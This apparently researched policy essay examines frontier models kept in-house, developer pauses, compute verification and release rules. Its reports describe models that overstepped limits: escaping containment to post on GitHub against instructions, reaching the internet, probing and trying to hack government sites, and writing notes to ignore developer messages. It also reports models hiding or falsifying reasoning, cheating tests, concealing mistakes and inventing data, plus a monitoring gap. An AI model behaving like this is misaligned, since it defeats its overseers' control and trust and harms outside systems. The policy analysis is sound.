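OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches its "High" tier to have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" tier must also have them during development, so keeping it in-house doesn't avoid the requirement.

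On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told reporters it would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

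A second announcement followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of post-training, a model learns by trial and error. The post does not give a start date for the pause. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller runs and tests were going ahead. Many Astra jobs also remained on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

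These measures took computing power as well as time. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 additional units of computation for every 100 its models used while being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most 36 days after the finding. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers then used it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Such demand gives a developer a strong reason to meet a safety standard and release the model instead of keeping it in-house.

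Anthropic, by contrast, said days before OpenAI's second announcement that it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that neither company was stopping. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to pause as well as a safety one.

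### Stopping quickly and restarting quietly

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and any use with tools for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October.

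News of the pause came out on about 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described the decision as coming just hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, but by OpenAI's own dates the pause was already five days old. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

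OpenAI was slower to announce the restart. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't say so until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that internal use had also resumed. For 22 days, anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have thought its most capable models were still idle.

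OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold some details. While testing its new defences, it had found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and publishing too early could have helped attackers. That would explain a delay in describing the flaw, but not in giving the date training restarted.

OpenAI also made some use of its strongest models during the pause. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company used them to attack its own containment, and they found several ways out, which engineers then closed. OpenAI probably could not have tested the barriers properly without these models.

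On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

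Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. This would apply a safety requirement well before release, although OpenAI called the most rigorous version of such documents an aspiration.

The table also includes an earlier pause affecting an OpenAI mathematics model.

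| Case (2026) | What stopped | What continued | Who decided | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Internal use from 24 February; later, use by security partners | Anthropic | 7 April |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Internal access, for a time | Limited internal access after new safeguards | OpenAI | 20 July, weeks after access resumed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customer access from 12 June; Fable 5 due back on 1 July | Development | US government for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else | 12 June |
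| GPT-5.6 | Full public launch | Use by vetted partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | By 26 June |
| Astra | Internal work below the new security standard | Work that met the standard | OpenAI, under its framework | 7 August, the day after the finding |
| OpenAI's models for release | Reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest run for longer | Smaller runs and tests | OpenAI | 18 August |
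| OpenAI's most capable models | Training, evaluation and use with tools, 20 September to 1 October | Tests of containment | OpenAI | About 25 September; the restart on 23 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | The decision did not rule out internal work | OpenAI | 28 September, through the press |

### Seeing an unreleased model through its results

People sometimes learn about a hidden model from what it produces. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The public then knew that the company had a model capable of original mathematics, but did not know how the model behaved when staff used it.

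In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a pause in internal access to one of its models. Staff had told the model to post the results of one test only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the test's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment and posted the results on GitHub. Because of incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access, designed new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. It told the public several weeks after restoring access.

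OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people working on the same problem had already seen the method, and several used it to set new records. While another company was evaluating Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Claude also found the post and used the method in its own entry, even though nobody outside OpenAI was allowed to use the OpenAI model behind it.

In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

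Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that found it, so a proof is unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do. It doesn't show whether the model deceives its users or tries to escape, and a company that publishes a proof is choosing to show the model at its best. The Hugging Face break-in also revealed an unreleased model, though nobody at OpenAI chose to reveal it.

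### Should future models stay in-house?

Mills reported on 24 November that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use future ones only internally. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some also wanted the companies to stop training new models.

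The sources were worried about controlling the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for whoever was checking. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

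OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed that withholding a model solves the problem, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and pointed to Anthropic's delay in pre-training a recent model.

These reports are the best evidence so far that a developer might withhold models as a lasting policy and not just for a few months of testing. The sources are anonymous, though, and described a debate rather than a decision. The employees wanted to keep dangerous models away from customers, and nothing in the reports suggests that they were trying to avoid a regulator or a threshold, which is the motive critics usually have in mind. Withholding the models would still keep them out of public view, because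 California and New York require a public report only at release.

### How wide is the internal–public gap?

We can estimate the gap in months by comparing the date when a company had a working model with the date when the public could use one of similar ability. Both dates are known for few models, and most of the known dates are the earliest or latest possible rather than exact.

| Model | Working in-house | Similar model open to the public | Gap |
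|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Fable 5, by 12 June 2026 | At most about 3½ months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By May 2026 | The model itself was still in-house on 20 July | At least 2 months for that model |
| Astra | By 6 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, by 11 September 2026 | Unknown; at most 36 days from the finding |

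For Mythos Preview, the estimate depends on treating Fable 5 as its equal. That seems fair for most uses, since Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic calls Fable 5 a "Mythos-class" model, but it doesn't work for hacking, which Fable 5's safeguards were meant to limit. Anthropic has kept the two versions since then. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a Fable 5.2 with safeguards alongside the Mythos model, and warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks. Part of the gap therefore now comes from what Anthropic lets people do with a model, and that part could last however soon the company releases the next one.

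*Beware delaying public deployment* gives a larger figure, "4 months and counting" in late June, because it counts the time until Anthropic releases Mythos itself. This is a reasonable measure of how long one model stays hidden, but the count never ends if a company skips a model and releases its successor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

There is no sign that the gap, measured in months, has grown since GPT-4, and the longest well-dated gap is still the one from 2022 and 2023. However, four models are far too few to establish a trend, and the sample leaves out any model that a company has never mentioned. The research prototype from the Hugging Face break-in had no planned release date, so its gap could never have closed.

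The gap in ability between the best internal and public models has probably grown, because a month's lead makes a bigger difference when models improve faster. Suppose, using invented rates, that some measure of ability used to double every 12 months and now doubles every four. A six-month lead used to make the internal model 41 per cent better on that measure, while a lead of only three and a half months now makes it 83 per cent better. Anthropic found that Mythos had improved by more than the earlier trend would predict, and the employees who spoke to Axios described a large gap in November. Neither source measured the gap over time, so this conclusion is much less certain than the dates.

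### Did the thresholds hide models or expose them?

Astra is the only one of these cases that clearly began with a developer reaching its own capability threshold. OpenAI's framework may have delayed the release by up to 36 days while some internal work continued. But the public learned about a dangerous ability the day after OpenAI did, weeks before anyone could buy the model. Without the framework, OpenAI might have said nothing until the launch.

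The government's restrictions fit the critics' claim better. Without the June order, the public would have had Fable 5 for those 19 days, and without the government's request, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-5.6 sooner. Both restrictions limited access to a finished model while development continued. But they were short, and the government acted case by case without announcing in advance what level of ability would lead to an order.

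Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra are harder to count as evidence for either side. In both cases, the company decided for itself that a release would be too dangerous. Anthropic's and OpenAI's explanations concern hacking and unauthorised behaviour, and nothing in the record contradicts them, though a critic could say that fear of regulation influenced either company.

The time before the public was told varied much more than one would expect under a consistent policy. OpenAI took one day to announce the Astra finding, about five days to announce the September pause and 22 days to announce that the pause had ended. Anthropic took 42 days to report that staff were using Mythos. The longest delay was for the earliest of six safety incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September, which had happened about 11 months before, in October of the previous year (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses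 six new safety incidents*).

The quickest announcement was about the threshold, which is encouraging, but this is only one case, and it came during intense public attention. News of the Hugging Face break-in had come out two weeks earlier, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That pressure might have led to the same announcement even without a framework. The frameworks are also voluntary, so neither company has to keep reporting this way. Anthropic had already softened its commitment to pause, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August.

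OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six business days to disclose simple incidents and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, counting from when its review teams classify them. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior managers if a reviewer overrules them.

### Has anyone documented concealment?

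None of these cases clearly shows a developer hiding something that the law required it to report. Holding back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra was lawful. No law required OpenAI to announce that training had resumed, although announcing it would have been more open. Kai Chen, who helps lead OpenAI's alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing the six incidents voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for disclosing such incidents.

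Some of the incidents may have fallen under California's law, which took effect in January 2026. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote notes to itself, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such notes. It is debatable whether this meets the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident. Any report to the state would be confidential, so the lack of documented concealment is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

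There is much better evidence that OpenAI itself did not know everything its models were doing. OpenAI said that before August, it did not monitor every training run and internal use in which models had tools. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data. Earlier in the year, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

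By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some outsiders noticed such activity themselves. The evaluation group Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. Transluce could detect the attempt because the agents had reached a computer outside OpenAI. Only OpenAI could have detected it if the agents had stayed on the company's own machines.

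## Could a company or a state hide frontier development?

Outsiders cannot detect an AI agent that stays on its developer's own computers, but they can often find the computers. Researchers measure computing power in H100s, a chip that Nvidia sells for data centres. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the legal threshold in California and New York, would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days if each ran at 40 per cent of its top speed. The developer also needs a building, as much electricity as a town uses, skilled staff and a lot of money. All of these leave traces, but most show only that somebody could be training a frontier model.

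### Chips, buildings and electricity

Chip makers and their customers know the most about who owns the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could leave only about a million unaccounted for. That is 5 per cent of the total, but over 30 times as many as the training run above needs. Sales records also don't show where a chip is now or how it is being used.

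New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares this with nuclear technology, where each type of controlled equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Anyone with satellite images can look for data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. One program for classifying such images found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Building permits and company documents can confirm what a site is for, but not which models are being trained there.

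Electricity companies may be able to detect much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use as much power as 20 American homes. They use it day and night, whereas most businesses use far more during the day than at night. In a sample of buildings with a high average load, only 0.8 per cent used power as steadily as AI chips would.

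BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, has found hidden loads of about this size. Cannabis growers were stealing its electricity at roughly 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate. BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the thefts by over 80 per cent.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about detecting small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. To tell them apart, Parshall proposes checking how steady the load is as well as its size. This requires data from the whole grid, which a government can get at home but probably not from a rival. It also misses power that a site generates for itself, and it can't detect a few chips that share a meter with a large business. Inspectors would have to visit such places. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make about 30,000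 visits a year, similar to the number US workplace safety inspectors make now.

Parshall gives inspectors two years to find a hidden network, because a longer training run wouldn't be worth starting. A later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. The longest worthwhile run lasts 1 ÷ (h + s + i) years, where h, s and i are the continuous yearly growth rates of chips' value for money, training efficiency and spending. The two-year figure assumes that a treaty has slowed efficiency gains to 50 per cent a year. If efficiency tripled every year instead, the longest worthwhile run would last about ten months, and inspectors would have only that long to find the network.

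### Cloud records, staff and money

A company that rents out computing power knows who is using its chips, how many and for how long. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that auditors could receive anonymised reports of this use. They could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that a chip was busy with undeclared work, without revealing what the work was. If a developer owns its data centres, no outside company keeps these records, so an auditor would need access to the developer's own records.

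Staff know far more than these records show, including what a model can do and whether the company has reported it. Outsiders may also notice where researchers go. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Such moves are weaker evidence of a hidden project than they would be in a field where everyone publishes, because many AI researchers already do work they can't discuss.

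Banks, investors and auditors can see a company's spending. A listed company's accounts show roughly how much it spends on equipment, and so how much computing it could do. They reveal very little about how it has used the equipment, because the same chips may train a new model one week and serve customers the next.

### Why companies and states differ

A frontier company has little need for a secret data centre, because it can do undisclosed work in a known one. In July 2026, outsiders knew that OpenAI had enormous computing power, but they learned about its research prototype only after the break-in at Hugging Face. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) stress in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that finding a data centre is far from enough to know how its owner uses it. Testing a company's public products doesn't reveal the models it hasn't released.

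A large company could probably hide a model's capabilities for some time, but it would struggle to hide that it was working at the frontier. Any employee who knows about an illegal project could report it, suppliers and investors may talk, and the government can demand documents or send inspectors.

A state can classify the project, put it on a military base and punish anyone who talks, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program. Foreign satellites can still photograph the site without permission, but aircraft need access to the country's airspace, and checking electricity records requires the local utility's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s that a state is trying to hide, though one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

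A developer may also be able to train one model across several smaller sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think a state could probably hide clusters that each contain 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, if it could get the chips. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret buildings.

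An honest state may struggle to prove that it has no hidden project, because it may be unwilling to let rivals into the military sites where they would most expect to find one.

### What inspectors could establish

Scher and Thiergart's simplest proposal needs no new technology. Each country declares its AI data centres and chips, inspectors count a random sample, and cameras monitor the rest between visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds checks on anything leaving the building. The sample can be small. If 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

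Inspectors then know where the chips are, but not how the company is using them. They could find out by accounting for all the chips' working time. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s. In 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million. If inspectors can confirm how the company used 90 per cent of the time, the remaining 21.6 million chip-hours are too few for that run. They are still enough for a run three times the size of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and over a year the unexplained time would add up to enough for the 10²⁶ FLOP run.

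Inspectors could check a company's records by repeating small parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also compare the records with the chips' power use or with the data passing between the chips. Another option is to restrict data flow between groups of chips, so that each group can run a finished model but can't efficiently join a large training run.

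Baker and colleagues sort these methods into six "layers". Three use technology and three rely on people.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Where a chip is and what it has run | At least two years away in late 2024; up to five for new chips | Tampering; older chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the work matches the company's records | One to three years for some versions | Both sides have to trust the device |
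| Power sensors and repeated work | Whether the records account for all the computing | Needs research and a trusted data centre | Margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Anything staff know | Little preparation | Depends on staff loyalty |
| Interviews | Anything staff know | Little preparation | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything | Already in use | Hard for third parties to check |

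Scher and Thiergart made the time estimates in November 2024. Barnett wrote in 2026 that methods for monitoring chips still had to advance beyond prototypes, which suggests that progress has been slow. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve several problems.

Using several detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation have an 87.5 per cent chance between them. But whistleblowing and interviews both fail if everyone involved is loyal, so adding interviews to whistleblowing may improve detection much less than adding an independent method would.

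All six layers are better at measuring computing than at measuring how dangerous an AI system is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, but that nobody has a comparable way to detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance.

Training is also easier to verify than use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on detecting unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment to later research. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors who could reliably detect a large training run might therefore miss staff using the finished model.

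### When inspection reveals too much

A reliable inspection only helps if the other side allows it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such refusals are the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. An inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could exploit what it learns, and sometimes no inspection meets both conditions.

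Suppose a secret weapons project costs a state 5 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 200. The expected gain from cheating is then 35. If the other side finds out, the state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 50. The other side will find out if the project succeeds, and inspectors have a probability p of catching it if it hasn't succeeded yet. The expected loss is therefore 50 × (0.2 + 0.8p), which equals the expected gain when p is 62.5 per cent.

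If spies and satellites have only a 30 per cent chance of catching the project, the state has to admit inspectors. But suppose any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of catching it would also expose the state's defences so badly that its rival would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. No agreement would then be possible, although both sides would prefer one to an arms race. A less revealing inspection method that raised this limit to 70 per cent would make an agreement possible again.

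Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, whose construction spies could observe, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its forces were. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles after American officials devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of other types.

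The cases are persuasive about why particular talks failed, but three periods are too few to show how often secrecy is the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are willing, in principle, to make a deal.

AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because its most valuable secrets are easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary portable drive, and an inspector who read the training code would remember it. But an inspector who counts chips learns little that a rival could use. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore suggests that states will accept limits on the number and location of chips more readily than rules about how they train their models.

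Chips also have both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian benefits. An inspector can't tell from the outside whether a chip is helping to design a drug or a weapon, and a closer inspection may expose both kinds of work.

Baker and colleagues propose something like the missile sensor. The developer would load its model onto a secure computer, the inspector would load a test, and the computer would release only the result. A pass or fail result is one bit, compared with 8 trillion bits in a terabyte of weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break into current hardware.

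*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. It suggests that hardware designed to keep weights from leaving could also help states verify each other's promises. If so, better security would make inspection easier to accept as well as making secrets easier to keep.

A neutral inspector could also help, but only if both sides trust it. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA infiltrated earlier inspection teams in Iraq. A company dealing with its own government may worry more about leaks to competitors or an order to stop development. A test that reveals only a pass or fail would reduce the risk of leaks, but it couldn't prevent such an order.

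### Could cheaper training make checks useless?

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett argues that governments may soon lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all want to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to stop the most dangerous development. His plan would ban training above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training cheaper.

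The plan could fail if chips spread to too many owners for governments to find, or if developers learn to train large models across many small sites or to build equally capable models with far fewer chips. Estimates of how much the computation needed for a given capability falls each year range from 3-fold to 60-fold. At the slower rate, the run that needs 29,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 within a year, and 10,000 is about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. At the faster rate, that drop would take about three months.

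Getting down to 29 chips would take about six years at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one. The difference matters because six years might be long enough to negotiate a treaty and replace most of the world's chips with ones that inspectors can monitor. Barnett also expects that AI able to do research would speed up the trend and make restrictions on human researchers much less effective.

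These calculations are about reaching a fixed level of ability. Scher and Thiergart note that developers with the most chips can use the same improved methods, so they may still build the most capable models. Cheaper training would then make it harder to stop people from building today's models, but it wouldn't necessarily make future frontier development easier to hide. Baker and colleagues accept that no government can keep a given ability scarce forever, and think verification should instead help states understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

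Barnett's argument about hardware depends on how many chips escape tracking. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and Barnett agrees that new chips are much easier to track than old ones. But he is right that looking only at the untracked share can be misleading. If that share stayed at 5 per cent while the total number of chips doubled, the number of untracked chips would double too.

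His strongest point may be that no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted, since training leaves many copies on different machines. Once somebody has trained a dangerous enough model, governments would have to monitor its use as well as further training. The plan allows people to keep running existing models because it assumes that none could cause a catastrophe or help build a model that could. That assumption became less secure that same month, when OpenAI found that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra.

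Barnett describes what governments would need to be highly confident that nobody is breaking a ban. He acknowledges that such monitoring is less relevant to rules based on liability or on companies' own reports. To enforce a reporting rule like California's, officials need to know who the large developers are and what they are doing, but not to find every chip in the world.

He also admits that nobody can identify the point at which restraint becomes impossible, and concludes that governments should act early. That follows only if acting early imposes little burden, as he believes. Tracking existing chips might impose little, but he also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards renting from large cloud companies. A university or start-up that wanted its own chips might not consider that a small burden.

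## How can rules slow development without hiding it?

Governments would have to find nearly every large group of chips to enforce a worldwide ban on frontier training. Rules for a handful of known companies depend more on when their duties start. If duties start only at release, a company has a reason to keep a model in-house, where its own research can continue at full speed. Starting them at training or internal use removes that reason.

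### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment*, the blog post that counted the months Anthropic had held back Mythos, makes the most direct case against rules that take effect at release. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI escapes human control. The post advises against delaying a model's release without also slowing development and internal use.

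The post starts with how an AI might take power. A company's staff use a model for AI research, and it helps build a more capable successor. If that successor can't yet take over, the company uses it to build the next one. Although the disaster would follow a release, a check at that point may come too late, because a model that does most of the research can shape its successor's goals. If the model has harmful goals, or secretly serves a few people in the company, the successor may too. The successor may also be capable enough to pass its safety tests, influence the decision to release it, or escape.

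A wide gap between a company's internal models and its public ones would do further harm. People outside the company would have less time to prepare for what AI can do, outside safety researchers would have to study older models, and a few people would control abilities that nobody else had. The post's guess is that giving a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, misses most of the benefits of a full release.

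For these reasons the post is wary even of SB 53 and the EU AI Act, whose requirements could delay a release. That seems too harsh on SB 53, because a large developer that withholds a model avoids little except having to publish its results.

### When a delay is worth having

The argument is weakest where the danger is misuse by customers. The post accepts that a delay reduces misuse for weeks or months, but says the effect over one to five years is unclear. In the long run, it says, delays probably make misuse worse, because society gets less practice at dealing with each new ability. The post also concluded that Mythos posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. About six weeks later, OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, so that conclusion would be harder to defend for later models.

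AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) calls the months before release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable one. If there were 10,000 such flaws, and defenders with the model repaired 1 per cent of the remaining ones each day, they would repair about 2,600 in the first month but fewer than 600 in the sixth. On these invented figures, the first few months of delay provide most of the benefit, but only if defenders have access to the model.

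A government could instead permanently keep the public's models behind the most advanced ones, so that defenders always had a head start. The post treats this as a serious option but notes that it would be expensive and require great discipline. If a much better model then reached the public suddenly, people would be less ready for it than if models had improved in small steps.

Faster research by rivals may be the biggest drawback of releasing a model, as the post concedes. Other companies can use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers. Suppose five companies each do one unit of research a month, and one of them develops a model that doubles the research speed of any company using it. Together they do six units a month if only the developer uses the model, and ten if the developer releases it and all five use it.

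The post's guess is that the benefits of release still outweigh this. It also suggests safeguards that stop customers from using a model for frontier AI research, and Anthropic has begun to try such safeguards. If they worked, the total in the example would stay at six after release. If the developer also had to wait before using the model for its own research, the total would fall back to five. So a rule meant to slow development should directly limit research use, both inside and outside the company.

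### Testing before staff use a model

The evaluation group METR also thinks that checks at release come too late, but it wants earlier tests rather than earlier releases. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, warns that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and the model itself could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. A test after months of internal use can't prevent harm that happens during those months.

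METR therefore asks developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wants them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, because someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist. It would also keep tests before release, which can prevent misuse by customers. Stix and colleagues would add a test for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

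A test required before internal use removes the advantage of keeping a model in-house, because the company has to run the test either way. The test can be quick, as Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos was, but a check that short can miss a lot. A longer test holds the developer back most when the model would be most useful for research, which is also when the danger is greatest. Delaying use can also make it harder to keep the model safe, since a company learns how a model behaves partly by using it. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests learning this in less sensitive work than AI research. For models that could automate most AI research, it proposes that companies release them to the public before using them for that research.

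### Would a power to block releases widen the gap?

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models be treated like aeroplanes. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal went further than testing, because the government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

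A framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay offers lawmakers several versions of this power. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent political favouritism, lawmakers could allow the agency to act only on listed failings, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. They could also require it to go through a court.

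By itself, officials' power to block a model would probably widen the gap between internal and public models. If they blocked one, customers would lose it, but nothing in the framework clearly stops the developer's staff from using it. The framework does make such a model harder to hide. Every six months, developers would have to publish a risk report covering any internal model "substantially riskier" than those on sale, and an independent evaluator would get access to their most capable models. Even so, if staff started using a new model just after one report, the public might not read about it for six months.

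Unclear rules would widen the gap. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy group's plan for federal regulation, criticizes the Trump administration for regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't change its model to meet them in advance, and may keep it in-house.

Testing capacity also affects how long releases are delayed. Suppose a government centre can test 12 models a year and developers submit 18. If every model must be tested before it goes on sale, six are still waiting at the end of the first year, and the last of them will wait another six months. If developers may release a model once a deadline passes, the queue disappears, along with much of the protection. The Institute for Security and Technology made this criticism of the framework it reviewed.

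The gap depends on what the company may do while everyone else waits. In September, Amodei suggested developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The table applies both of his ideas to a model finished on day 0, assuming the tests take 60 days.

| Rule | Staff can use it for AI research | The public can use it | The public is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Day 0 | Day 60 | 60 days behind |
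| Test before release or internal use | Day 60 | Day 60 | Level |
| Test before release, and a 90-day wait before research use | Day 90 | Day 60 | 30 days ahead |

Only the second and third rules slow the developer's own research. The third rule lets staff use a model for research from day 90 even if it fails its test, so lawmakers would have to extend the wait until the model passes. Both rules also let any competitor the law doesn't cover catch up by two or three months with each new model.

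### What developers could disclose about internal models

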